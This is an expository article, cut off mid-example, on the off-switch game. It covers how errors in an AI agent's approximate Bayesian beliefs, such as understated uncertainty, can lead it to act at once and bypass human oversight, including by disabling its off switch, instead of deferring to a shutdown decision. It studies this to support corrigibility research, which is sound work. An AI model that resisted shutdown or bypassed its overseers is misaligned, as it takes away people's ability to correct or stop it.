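# Approximate Bayesian Learning and the Incentive to Accept Shutdown

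## The off-switch game and why an uncertain agent would wait

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a machine that can act on its own judgement, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether it may act. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game* to study whether a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system would let people turn it off. They considered a machine that aims to serve a human but is unsure what she wants. They proved that if the human chooses well, such a machine never expects to lose by waiting for her decision, and it expects to gain whenever it thinks the action might be good or bad for her.

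The proof concerns an ideal reasoner, which assigns a probability to every possibility, revises those probabilities by an exact rule when evidence arrives, and always picks the option with the best average outcome. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and it is far from obvious that they do any of this. They may come close to the ideal, produce similar behaviour in another way, or do neither. This leaves open how much of the result holds for a reasoner that is not ideal.

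The off-switch game addresses an old worry that a machine might resist being switched off. In 1951, Alan Turing spoke of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, since staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, made the same point about a household robot: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Others replied that a machine would resist only if somebody programmed it to. The game turns this disagreement into a decision problem with a definite solution.

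Uncertainty is one of several proposed remedies. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists three others, which are designing the agent to be indifferent to human interference, preventing it from learning that shutdown is possible, and making it prefer shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the usual requirements for a solution: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks nor forces the use of the switch, and it otherwise pursues its objectives effectively.

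### Beliefs, expected utility and training

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, and its posterior is the set it holds after new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the agent calculates its posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Philosophers call this exact form of updating conditionalisation.

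Suppose a household robot thinks there is a 30% chance that a guest takes sugar in her coffee. It then sees her pull the sugar bowl closer, which 80% of sugar-takers do and 20% of other guests do. The probability that she takes sugar and pulls the bowl closer is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that she doesn't take sugar but still pulls it closer is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The posterior probability that she takes sugar is therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

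Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an option is the average over its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the advice to choose the option with the highest expected value back to Antoine Arnauld in the seventeenth century. In the coffee example, suppose adding sugar is worth +10 if the guest takes sugar and −10 if she does not, while leaving the cup alone is worth 0. Before the evidence, adding sugar has an expected utility of −4, so the robot should leave the cup alone. After the evidence, the expected utility rises to about +2.6, so the robot should add the sugar. Saying that such a robot "believes" or "expects" something means only that it has a probability distribution and computes averages from it.

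Neural networks are built differently. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Developers train it by feeding in examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Language models are first trained this way to predict the next word in a text. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and receives a score for each, called a reward, instead of correct answers to copy. Training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines both methods. People compare the network's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and its scores serve as the reward for further training of the first network.

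No step of this process requires anyone to write down a prior over what humans want or to program the network to apply Bayes' rule to it. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow rules such as maximising expected utility, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. A trained network might still behave as if it followed one, but whether it does is a question for experiments, which the off-switch game does not settle.

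### The game and its payoffs

The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called assistance games. The simplest, as Russell describes it, has one human and one robot. The human knows the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, and the robot must maximise that same function without knowing it. The robot starts with a prior over what the function might be and updates it as the two interact, using commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states the underlying principles: the robot is initially uncertain about human preferences, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In most AI development, by contrast, developers fix an objective in advance and the machine pursues it.

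Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce this to a single decision. The robot has one action in mind, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U but cannot simply write down her preferences for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first and has three choices:

1. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight, for instance by disabling the off switch. The human then gets U, whatever it is.
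2. It can wait, which means telling the human what it proposes to do and leaving the decision to her. If she lets it proceed she gets U, and if she switches it off she gets 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which gives 0.

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Setting the value of shutdown to zero is only a choice of scale. A positive U means the action is better for the human than having the robot off, and a negative U means it is worse. Both players receive the same payoff, so the game has no built-in conflict of interest.

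The quantity of interest is the incentive to wait, Δ (delta). It is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E is the expected value under the robot's own probabilities, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the larger of E[U], the value of acting at once, and 0, the value of switching off. When Δ is positive, waiting is best. When Δ is negative, the robot acts at once if E[U] is positive and switches itself off if E[U] is negative.

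### Theorem 1

Suppose the human is rational in the sense that she lets the action proceed if U is zero or more and switches the robot off if U is negative. Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then shows that Δ is never negative, so waiting is always among the best moves. It also shows that if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only best move.

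The proof is a comparison between waiting and acting at once. If the action is good, the human allows it and both choices give the same result. If the action is bad, acting at once does the damage, while waiting leads to a shutdown worth zero. The advantage of waiting is therefore the average loss it avoids, which is the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss in those cases.

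If the action is bad, waiting and switching off both yield zero. If it is good, only waiting secures the benefit. The average advantage of waiting over switching off is therefore the probability that U is positive times its average value when it is positive.

Δ is the smaller of these two advantages because it compares waiting with the better of the two alternatives. Neither advantage can be negative, which proves the first part. If U has a nonzero probability of being positive and a nonzero probability of being negative, both advantages are greater than zero, which proves the second part.

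The robot waits because only the human's answer lets it tell good actions from bad ones, not because the payoffs reward obedience. The argument holds even when the robot is nearly sure that the action is good. Δ is then small, because there is little expected loss left to avoid, but it reaches zero only when the robot rules out one of the two signs altogether. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the result to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. I. J. Good proved a general form of that theorem in 1967.

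### The hotel booking

Neth retells a numerical example of this from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). A software assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for a traveller without knowing how she feels about the price. It considers all values of the booking from −40 to 60 equally likely.

Booking at once is worth 10, the midpoint of the range, while doing nothing is worth 0. With only these two options, the assistant should book.

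If the agent asks first, the traveller approves when the true value is above zero. This has probability 0.6, and the values in that range average 30. With probability 0.4 she refuses and the outcome is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. Booking outright is worth 10, so Δ is 8. The method used in the proof gives the same figure. Bad bookings have probability 0.4 and an average loss of 20, so compared with booking outright, asking avoids an expected loss of 8. Compared with doing nothing, it preserves an expected gain of 18. Δ is the smaller of the two, 8.

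Bayes' rule shows where the 8 comes from. If the traveller approves, the assistant's posterior is uniform from 0 to 60, with an average of 30. If she refuses, it is uniform from −40 to 0, with an average of −20. Weighted by their probabilities, these averages come to 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10, the value of the booking before anyone asked. The assistant expects the answer to be useful because a refusal lets it take an outcome of 0 instead of an average of −20, an expected gain of 0.4 × 20 = 8. It doesn't expect the answer to raise its estimate of the booking's value on average.

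### Why a lightning strike gives no reason to wait

Waiting loses its advantage if the shutdown has nothing to do with the value of the action. Suppose the traveller never sees the proposal, and lightning cuts the power in 40% of cases before a delayed booking can go through. Waiting is now worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than the 10 from booking at once. The lightning interrupts as often as the traveller refused, but the value of waiting drops from 18 to 6 because lightning stops good and bad bookings alike.

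In general, if the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p, regardless of U, then waiting is worth p × E[U]. This can at best equal the larger of E[U] and 0, for instance when p is 1 and the interruption never comes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish their model from one that treats the human as merely part of the environment. A robot that models her as a source of random interruptions has no reason to keep the off switch working, and it has a reason to disable the switch when it expects the action to do good.

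Uncertainty about the goal is therefore not enough to make an agent wait. If an agent can't learn more about the value of its actions, it can replace its distribution with the average and make the same choice. An assistant that is certain the hotel is worth 10 and one whose distribution runs from −40 to 60, with an average of 10, make the same booking if nobody is going to answer. Russell makes the same point about assistance games in general, where uncertainty matters because the machine keeps learning about the human's preferences while it runs.

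### Humans who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

To handle such cases they define a noisily rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets an action of value U proceed with probability

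π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The human error parameter β (beta) sets how noisy the human's decisions are. As β approaches zero, she becomes the rational human of Theorem 1. As β grows without limit, her decision approaches a coin flip and carries no information about the action's value. In between, she errs less often when the stakes are larger. With β at 10, she lets through an action worth −30 about 5% of the time, but one worth −5 about 38% of the time.

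In the hotel example, if the traveller's β is 10, the value of waiting falls from 18 to about 16.5, still well above the 10 from booking at once. Waiting stops being the better choice only when β reaches roughly 43. At that level, she would approve the worst possible booking, worth −40, more than a quarter of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out how Δ depends on β when the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

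Wängberg and colleagues treat human irrationality more generally. Because the human has only two options, any kind of irrationality can be described as a probability of picking the worse one. They show that five numbers determine the robot's best move: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's reliability in each of those cases. If the traveller is right with the same probability r whether the booking is good or bad, waiting is worth 18r − 8(1 − r), which is better than booking at once when r is above about 69%.

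The expected loss from human error depends on which mistakes the human makes as well as how many. Across the assistant's range of values, the noisily rational traveller with β = 10 errs in about 14% of cases, which lowers expected value by about 1.5. A traveller who erred just as often but without regard to the stakes would lower it by about 3.6.

Waiting can be worthwhile despite the human's errors only if the robot is uncertain about U. A robot that is certain of U learns nothing from her answer, so it gains nothing that could offset her mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for such a robot only if the human is perfectly rational.

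### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 uses the following assumptions, some of which its authors state outright and others of which are built into the game.

- The robot's beliefs are correct, in that its prior is the very distribution from which U comes. The inequality Δ ≥ 0 does not itself need this, because Δ measures expected value by the robot's own probabilities, whatever they are. Correct beliefs ensure that the benefit the robot expects from waiting is, on average, the benefit the human gets. The strict version also requires the robot to give both signs of U some probability.
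- The robot computes expected utilities exactly and picks the option with the highest. Neth adds that it must be certain of updating by conditionalisation. In a single round of the game, Bayes' rule enters through the beliefs that the robot brings with it and through its forecast of what each answer would mean.
- The human's decision is informative. She knows U and chooses by its sign, and the robot receives her answer without error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) accordingly describes the original result as one about a fully informed, rational human. Her decision is also the robot's only source of further information about U.
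- Waiting is free. The action is worth as much after the human's answer as before it, the proposal does not change what she wants, and neither asking nor answering uses up anything of value.

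## What counts as approximating a Bayesian update

Theorem 1 describes what the robot should do given its beliefs, but a real system would have to form those beliefs first. The robot updates at up to three points: when it estimates the value of its action from earlier data, when it learns how reliable the human is, and, if it stays in control after hearing from her, when it responds to her request to shut down.

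### Where the updates occur

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate how a robot's estimate of an action's value could be formed, using the example of a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research what the action is worth to customers in general, and the customer gives a noisy estimate of its value to her. Suppose the value across customers follows a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. Suppose also that this customer's estimate is −10 and that the errors in such estimates have a standard deviation of 20. Because the two standard deviations are equal, Bayes' rule weights the two sources equally, and the posterior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 14. The robot starts the game with this distribution over U.

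In the original game, the robot knows β, which sets how reliable the human is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* likewise calculates the robot's payoffs with the human's noise level fixed. A robot that did not know the human's reliability would have to learn it from her past decisions. Suppose the hotel assistant thinks the traveller is equally likely to be careful, deciding rightly 95% of the time, or careless, deciding rightly 60% of the time. It then learns that one of her past decisions was a mistake. The probability that she is careful falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. The calculation is harder if nobody tells the assistant which decisions were mistakes. If the traveller refuses a booking that looks good, she may have erred or the booking may have been bad, so the assistant has to revise its beliefs about her reliability and her preferences together.

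In the basic game, the human's decision takes effect regardless of what the robot infers from it, so the robot never has to update on a shutdown request. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a game in which the robot does have to update. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for an assistance game.) On each turn, the human recommends an action, which may be to shut down, and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The robot assumes that the human recommends the best action at least 99% of the time.

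The same change to the hotel example shows how forecasting a refusal relates to obeying one. Suppose the traveller's β is 10 and the assistant keeps control of the booking after she refuses. By Bayes' rule, the refusal lowers the booking's average value from 10 to about −16, so the assistant cancels. If β is above roughly 43, the average stays positive and the assistant books anyway. Waiting stopped being better than booking at once at this same level of β, because the two differ only in the cases that the human would refuse. Waiting is therefore better exactly when the action is bad on average in those cases, so an exact reasoner that prefers waiting to acting will also comply with a refusal. An approximate reasoner calculates the forecast and the later update separately, and an error in either can make them disagree.

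### Four departures from the ideal

An agent can depart from the Bayesian ideal by having an approximate posterior, having an exact posterior from a misspecified model, choosing a poor action despite a good posterior, or having no explicit beliefs. A single example can distinguish these four cases, which people often confuse.

A household robot is about to recycle a stack of papers. It assigns a 10% probability to the papers mattering to its owner. Recycling them is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −50 if they matter, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The owner then says "stop", but the robot makes the final decision. She says "stop" for 90% of papers that matter and 10% of papers that don't, so the exact posterior probability that these papers matter is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. The expected value of recycling them is now −20, so an ideal robot stops.

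Suppose first that the robot has the right model but little computing time, and estimates the probability that the papers matter from a few random draws from the posterior. Recycling looks worthwhile only if the papers matter in fewer than one in six of the draws. This happens one time in eight with three draws and about one time in 800 with 20, so more computing time fixes the fault.

Now suppose the robot calculates perfectly but has the wrong model of its owner, in which she says "stop" equally often for both kinds of paper. Hearing "stop" then gives the robot no information, so the posterior stays at 10% and it recycles the papers. More computing time would not change this. The statistics textbook page *Approximation* similarly distinguishes simplifying the model, for instance by assuming that data follow a bell curve when they do not, from keeping the model and simplifying the calculation.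 Bayesian methods more often simplify the calculation.

A robot can also reach the correct 50% and still choose badly. Suppose its rule is to carry on unless the papers probably matter. At exactly 50% it carries on, because the rule ignores that a mistake does five times as much harm as a success does good. Good's theorem on free information assumes that the agent is certain about how it will update. Neth, citing the philosopher Brian Skyrms, notes that the agent must also be certain that it will choose the best act by its new beliefs. Neth adds that maximising expected utility is itself computationally intractable, so limited computing power can distort the agent's choices as well as its beliefs.

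Finally, suppose developers train a neural network to turn camera images and sound directly into movements, and reward it for stopping when the owner says "stop". The robot stops, as the ideal one does, but nothing in its design represents the probability that the papers matter. Training may have produced an internal quantity that plays this role, or the network may only have learned to stop when it hears the word. One correct stop is consistent with both explanations. Seeing how the robot responds to something unfamiliar, such as the owner saying "those are my tax records" instead, would give more evidence.

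A failure can be just as ambiguous. If the robot recycles the papers after its owner says "stop", the cause could be too few draws, a wrong model or a poor decision rule, and each needs a different fix.

### How close an approximation has to be

An approximation needs a limit on its error, since every wrong answer lies at some distance from the right one. The blog post *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology* makes this point about approximate Bayesianism in general. Anybody can achieve approximate Bayesianism if all decisions count as equivalent, but many problems still seem to require exponential amounts of computation if the approximation has to come within a constant factor of the right answer.

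Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, suggests that a proper use of the word "approximation" typically meets at least one of two conditions. Either an agent is trying to solve a problem with a method that falls short of the correct solution but saves enough resources to be worthwhile, or the method comes close to the correct solution, often as close as one likes, under well-specified conditions. A physicist's simulation of the orbits of several planets, used because she cannot solve the equations, meets both.

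Levy argues that many Bayesian models of the human mind meet neither condition. In one well-known model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall, they run a rough mental simulation of the physics only once or a few times, far less often than a physicist would. People are not deliberately saving effort when they do this, and a handful of runs can leave them far from the exact answer. Such models can even account for fallacies, such as judging that the tower is more likely to fall with the red bricks in front than to fall at all. Levy warns that even if a model containing an approximation describes the mind well, it doesn't follow that the mind approximates Bayesian inference.

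The same step would be just as doubtful for a neural network. However, developers may train a network specifically to match exact posteriors, in which case they are attempting the approximation, whether or not the network can be said to attempt anything.

For shutdown, a natural measure of closeness is whether the agent makes the decision that the exact posterior supports. The robot with the papers should stop whenever the probability that they matter is above one in six. If the exact figure is 50%, an estimate of 30% is 20 points off but does no harm, because the robot still stops. An estimate of 15% when the exact figure is 18% is only three points off, but it leads the robot to recycle the papers. *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference* takes a related approach to neural networks that have a probability distribution over their parameters, judging an approximation by its predictions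 because the individual parameters are often of no interest.

### Why exact updating is out of reach

The paper's example needs only a line of arithmetic because it has a single unknown with two possible values. A robot with 30 yes-or-no unknowns that affect one another faces more than a billion combinations, and each additional unknown doubles that number.

Computer scientists usually study this problem in Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables that directly affect each other, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every setting of the variables that point to it. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy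 to check. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time, and most experts believe that none exists.

*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the result holds because a Bayesian network can encode a logic puzzle. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag) gives such an encoding. Each unknown in the puzzle becomes a variable with a random value, and each rule becomes a variable that is true only if the values obey it. A chain of further variables ends in one that is true only if the values obey every rule. The probability that this last variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The paper's example has four unknowns with three possible values each, and three of the 81 combinations obey every rule, so the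 probability is 1/27. An algorithm that always found such probabilities quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

Approximate inference is also hard. Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a fixed distance of the true probability, and also NP-hard to guarantee one within a fixed factor of it. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, this applies to any permitted error below 0.5. An agent that answers "50%" to every question is never wrong by more than 0.5, so in the worst case even a slight improvement on that answer is hard to guarantee. Huggins adds that, on standard assumptions, the problem is also hard for randomized algorithms that only have to succeed with high probability. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm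 for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that it remains hard even if the agent has observed just one variable.

Some problems have no algorithm, however slow. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs a pair of random quantities that a computer can simulate to any accuracy, although no program can compute the distribution of one given the other. Such a program would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which Turing proved impossible. The difficulty arises with continuous quantities, because any exact value has probability zero and the usual ratio of probabilities is therefore undefined.

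Neth cites all three results to argue that AI agents will at best approximate conditionalisation. The non-computability result adds the least to this argument, because Ackerman and colleagues also prove that conditioning is computable, under suitable assumptions, for discrete evidence and for measurements with independent, sufficiently smooth noise. A human's decision to allow an action or switch the robot off is discrete, and most sensors are noisy. In practice, the obstacle is usually how long the calculation takes.

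### What the worst case leaves open

NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works for every network, unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. It does not establish how often hard networks occur. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag discuss the best-known way around this, which is to limit treewidth, a measure of how densely the variables are interconnected. If treewidth stays below a fixed limit, the time for exact inference grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Engineers apply this as a rule of thumb by letting only a few variables point to any one variable. The same paper shows that a method that accepts arbitrary networks needs this limit to be fast, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds.

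Restricting the probabilities can help too. Dagum and Luby's later paper gives a fast randomised algorithm for networks without extreme conditional probabilities, meaning ones very close to zero. Huggins explains that near-certain relationships let a network encode a logic puzzle, which real randomness prevents. *Average-Case Analysis of a Search Algorithm for Estimating Prior and Posterior Probabilities* (1993) instead presents a method that works best when extreme probabilities are present, as in diagnosing machines that rarely fail. The method can stop at any point and give an estimate with a bound on its error.

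Approximation still does not make Bayesian inference tractable in general. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue that approximate algorithms run quickly and perform well only on the restricted set of inputs for which the problem is tractable. They say that researchers whose algorithms run quickly should identify that restriction rather than conclude that the hardness results do not matter in practice. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that the restrictions that make exact inference tractable are well known, but those that make approximate inference tractable are less so.

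An agent's update gets harder as its model includes more. A robot that is uncertain only about whether some papers matter can update exactly. Carey argues that for uncertainty to make a system safe, the system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning on this scale is intractable, so its designers would have to rely on heuristics and approximations. A larger model is less likely to omit something important, but its posterior is cruder.

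### How the main methods work and where they err

Suppose the hotel assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the traveller is on expenses, in which case the booking is worth about 20, and a 30% chance that she is paying for herself, in which case it is worth about −30. Within each case the value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The exact posterior has two separate peaks and an average of 5.

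Variational inference replaces this posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The developer chooses the family, such as single bell curves, and an algorithm adjusts the curve's position and width to minimise the mismatch. The usual measure of mismatch heavily penalises a curve for covering values that have almost no probability under the posterior. The best single curve therefore sits on the peak at 20 and misses the one at −30. According to *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference*, success requires that the family contain a good approximation and that the method select it. Single bell curves fail the first requirement here.

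Another popular family treats the unknowns as independent of each other, which tends to produce overconfidence. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of 0.9, the approximation gives each one less than half its true spread. *Probabilistic Inference* classes variational inference as a best-effort method, which may be good enough but can also work badly.

The Laplace approximation finds the highest peak of the posterior and fits a bell curve there, whose width depends on how sharply the peak curves. It takes little computation, and it works well if there is plenty of data and the posterior has one symmetrical peak. It ignores everything far from that peak. In the hotel example, it gives the booking an average value of 20 and a chance of about 1 in 30,000 of being bad. The true chance is 30%, which is the assistant's main reason to ask the traveller.

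Sampling estimates probabilities by drawing random cases and counting them. The simplest version simulates the model many times and keeps the runs that match the evidence. For the robot with the papers, the owner says "stop" in about 18% of runs, and the papers matter in about half of those. Roughly 100 matching runs bring the estimate within ten percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, and halving the error takes four times as many. Sampling this way is slow when the evidence is rare, because hardly any runs match. Probabilities close to zero also make it hard to set the number of runs. Dagum and Chavez (1993) note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that, for one common way of setting this number, even determining whether it is finite is NP-hard.

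Markov chain Monte Carlo, a more efficient form of sampling, moves through the possible values in small random steps and spends more time where the posterior is high. With enough steps, it can come as close to the exact posterior as one likes. But a chain that starts near the peak at 20 may take a very long time to reach the one at −30, and until it does, its answer is as overconfident as Laplace's. Large neural networks have very many parameters and very large datasets. The textbook chapter *Approximate Bayesian methods* warns that either makes it hard for these algorithms to give accurate estimates in reasonable time, unless users modify them.

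An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train on the same task from different random starting points. The spread of the networks' answers is used to measure uncertainty. Training an ensemble does not require applying Bayes' rule, and the spread may not match that of the exact posterior. Networks with the same data and design can also make the same mistakes. If most of the training examples came from travellers on expenses, five networks might all value the booking at about 20, and the ensemble would appear certain even if that value were wrong.

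Developers can also train a network to output posteriors directly. They simulate many cases, each with a hidden value and the evidence it would produce, and train the network to predict a probability distribution over the hidden value from the evidence. With a suitable scoring rule, the exact posterior has the best average score. Most of the computation happens during training, so each later update is quick, which would suit an agent that has to respond to a shutdown request immediately.

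Such a network typically errs on evidence unlike its training cases. If the simulations rarely included a traveller who refused a seemingly excellent booking, the network's posterior after such a refusal could be badly wrong. The network also inherits any fault in the model behind the simulations, so misspecification and approximation error can occur together. Its advantage over a network that outputs only actions is that its beliefs are explicit, so developers can compare them with the exact posterior in problems small enough to calculate it.

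## How errors in the agent's beliefs change its reason to wait

Whether an error in the agent's posterior changes its choice depends on Δ. When the agent's beliefs are normally distributed, a simple formula for Δ shows how large an error must be before the agent stops waiting.

Suppose a software agent proposes to reorganise the files on a user's computer, and U is the number of hours this would save her. The exact posterior has a mean μ of 1 hour and a standard deviation σ of 1 hour, so there is about a 16% chance that the change would lose her time. The agent's approximate method gets the mean right but gives σ = 0.5, so the agent estimates that chance at about 2%.

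### If the human makes no mistakes

For a bell-curve belief and a human who always chooses correctly, the incentive to wait is

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at the point z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. |μ| is the size of μ without its sign.

The second term is the average loss from waiting if the interruptions were random. The user refuses 16% of the time, so if a power cut stopped the work equally often, the average loss would be 0.16 × 1 hour. The first term is the gain from her refusing in the bad cases rather than at random. With the exact posterior, the two terms are 0.242 and 0.159, so Δ is 0.083 hours, or about five minutes. With σ = 0.5, they are 0.027 and 0.023, so Δ is 0.004 hours, or about 15 seconds.

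Halving σ therefore removes about 95% of the incentive, but waiting is still the better choice. If the agent waits, the user's average benefit is still five minutes, because it depends on the true probabilities and not on what the agent expects.

Smaller errors change Δ less. If the approximation gives σ = 0.9, Δ is 0.060. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the general pattern, in which Δ grows as the agent becomes more uncertain and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction.

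When the belief's mean is positive, Δ is the average loss that a refusal would prevent, so it depends only on the part of the belief below zero. An approximation that is accurate elsewhere can still give a badly wrong Δ. In the earlier two-peaked hotel example, the exact Δ is 9, because there is a 30% chance of a loss averaging 30. The Laplace approximation fits only the peak at 20, which gives a Δ of less than 0.0001.

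Bell-curve beliefs are often approximations. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a robot learns how much butter a person likes in her risotto from comparisons between pairs of recipes. The exact posterior is skewed, but the paper approximates it with a bell curve to derive its results analytically. The robot's incentive to wait in the off-switch game therefore depends on how well the approximation fits the lower tail of the exact posterior.

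### If waiting has a cost

Theorem 1 assumes that waiting causes no loss. In practice the user has to read the proposal and answer it, and the work is delayed until she does. If the resulting loss is c, the agent should wait only if Δ is greater than c.

Suppose asking takes 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds. Under the exact posterior, waiting is still better than acting by 0.063 hours. The approximate agent expects to gain only 0.004 hours from the answer, so it acts without asking. The same reversal happens whenever asking takes between 0.004 and 0.083 hours. At 0.02 hours, the agent stops asking once its estimate of σ falls below about 0.67, which means understating its uncertainty by about a third.

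### If the human makes mistakes

A noisy human can reverse the choice even when waiting is free. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that with a bell-curve belief and a noisily rational human, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

Their proof shifts the bell curve and uses its symmetry. The same result follows from comparing pairs of possible values. Take a positive μ and two values of equal size, a gain of x and a loss of x. Compared with acting at once, waiting saves x if the human stops the bad action and loses x if she stops the good one. The formula for the noisily rational human makes her e^(x/β) times as likely to stop the bad action as the good one. The agent's belief makes the good value e^(2μx/σ²) times as likely as the bad one. The saving is therefore at least as large as the loss when

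x/β ≥ 2μx/σ²

The x cancels, leaving μ ≤ σ²/(2β). Since every pair gives the same condition, it also holds for the whole distribution.

For a given size of stake, whether the agent should wait depends on how well the human tells good actions from bad and how confident the agent already is that the action is good. It should wait if her judgement is more reliable than its own best guess. Understating σ makes that guess look more reliable than it is.

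In the file example, suppose β is 0.25 hours. The user is fairly reliable and approves only about 2% of changes that would lose her an hour. With the exact σ of 1, the threshold is 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2. The mean of 1 is below this, so the agent waits. With σ = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25/(2 × 0.25) = 0.5, and the agent acts without asking. Halving σ divides the threshold by four because the threshold is proportional to σ².

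An agent with the exact posterior prefers to wait whenever the level of human error, β, is below 0.5, while the overconfident agent prefers to wait only when β is below 0.125.

The threshold formula is exact only for bell curves, but it can be close for other shapes. The hotel assistant in the first example considered all values from −40 to 60 equally likely. That distribution has a mean of 10 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of about 833, so the formula gives a critical β of about 42, compared with a true value of roughly 43.

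Agrawal and colleagues show that Δ is the same for a belief and its mirror image around zero. If the agent expected the reorganisation to waste an hour instead of saving one, the same overconfidence would make it switch itself off without asking. The user would lose some useful work, but the agent would not have bypassed her.

### What Theorem 2 adds

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the size of Δ when the human makes mistakes. Their Theorem 2 states that, for a bell-curve belief,

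Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the human's probability of approval rises as the action gets better. C is a correction, meaning that she overrides what would have been the agent's best guess. The formula comes from a standard identity for bell curves, which says that the average of U times π(U) is μ times the average of π plus σ² times its average slope.

As before, the first term is the gain from the human's answers depending on the action's value, and the second is the loss from random interruptions of the same frequency. For a human who makes no mistakes, the formula reduces to the one given earlier. With β = 0.25, the exact posterior gives terms of about 0.240 and 0.181, so Δ is 0.059. The approximate posterior gives 0.047 and 0.068, so Δ is about −0.02. An agent using the approximate posterior acts at once, expecting to save a little over one minute,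 but gives up an expected benefit of 0.059 hours, or about three and a half minutes.

Theorem 2 applies to other kinds of human error besides the noisily rational one. It also shows that waiting is not optimal at any level of uncertainty if the average slope is negative, meaning that the human tends to approve worse actions more readily. However, it does not directly show where the agent stops waiting, because Pr(C) and the average slope depend on μ, σ and β. Agrawal and colleagues derive a threshold that gives this point for the noisily rational human.

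### How mean-field inference changes the variance

Mean-field variational inference, which treats the unknowns as independent, would produce the halved σ from the file example in a simple case. Suppose reorganising the files saves time on finding both letters and photos. The agent is equally uncertain about the two savings, which have a correlation of 0.75 because both depend on how often the user searches for things instead of remembering where they are.

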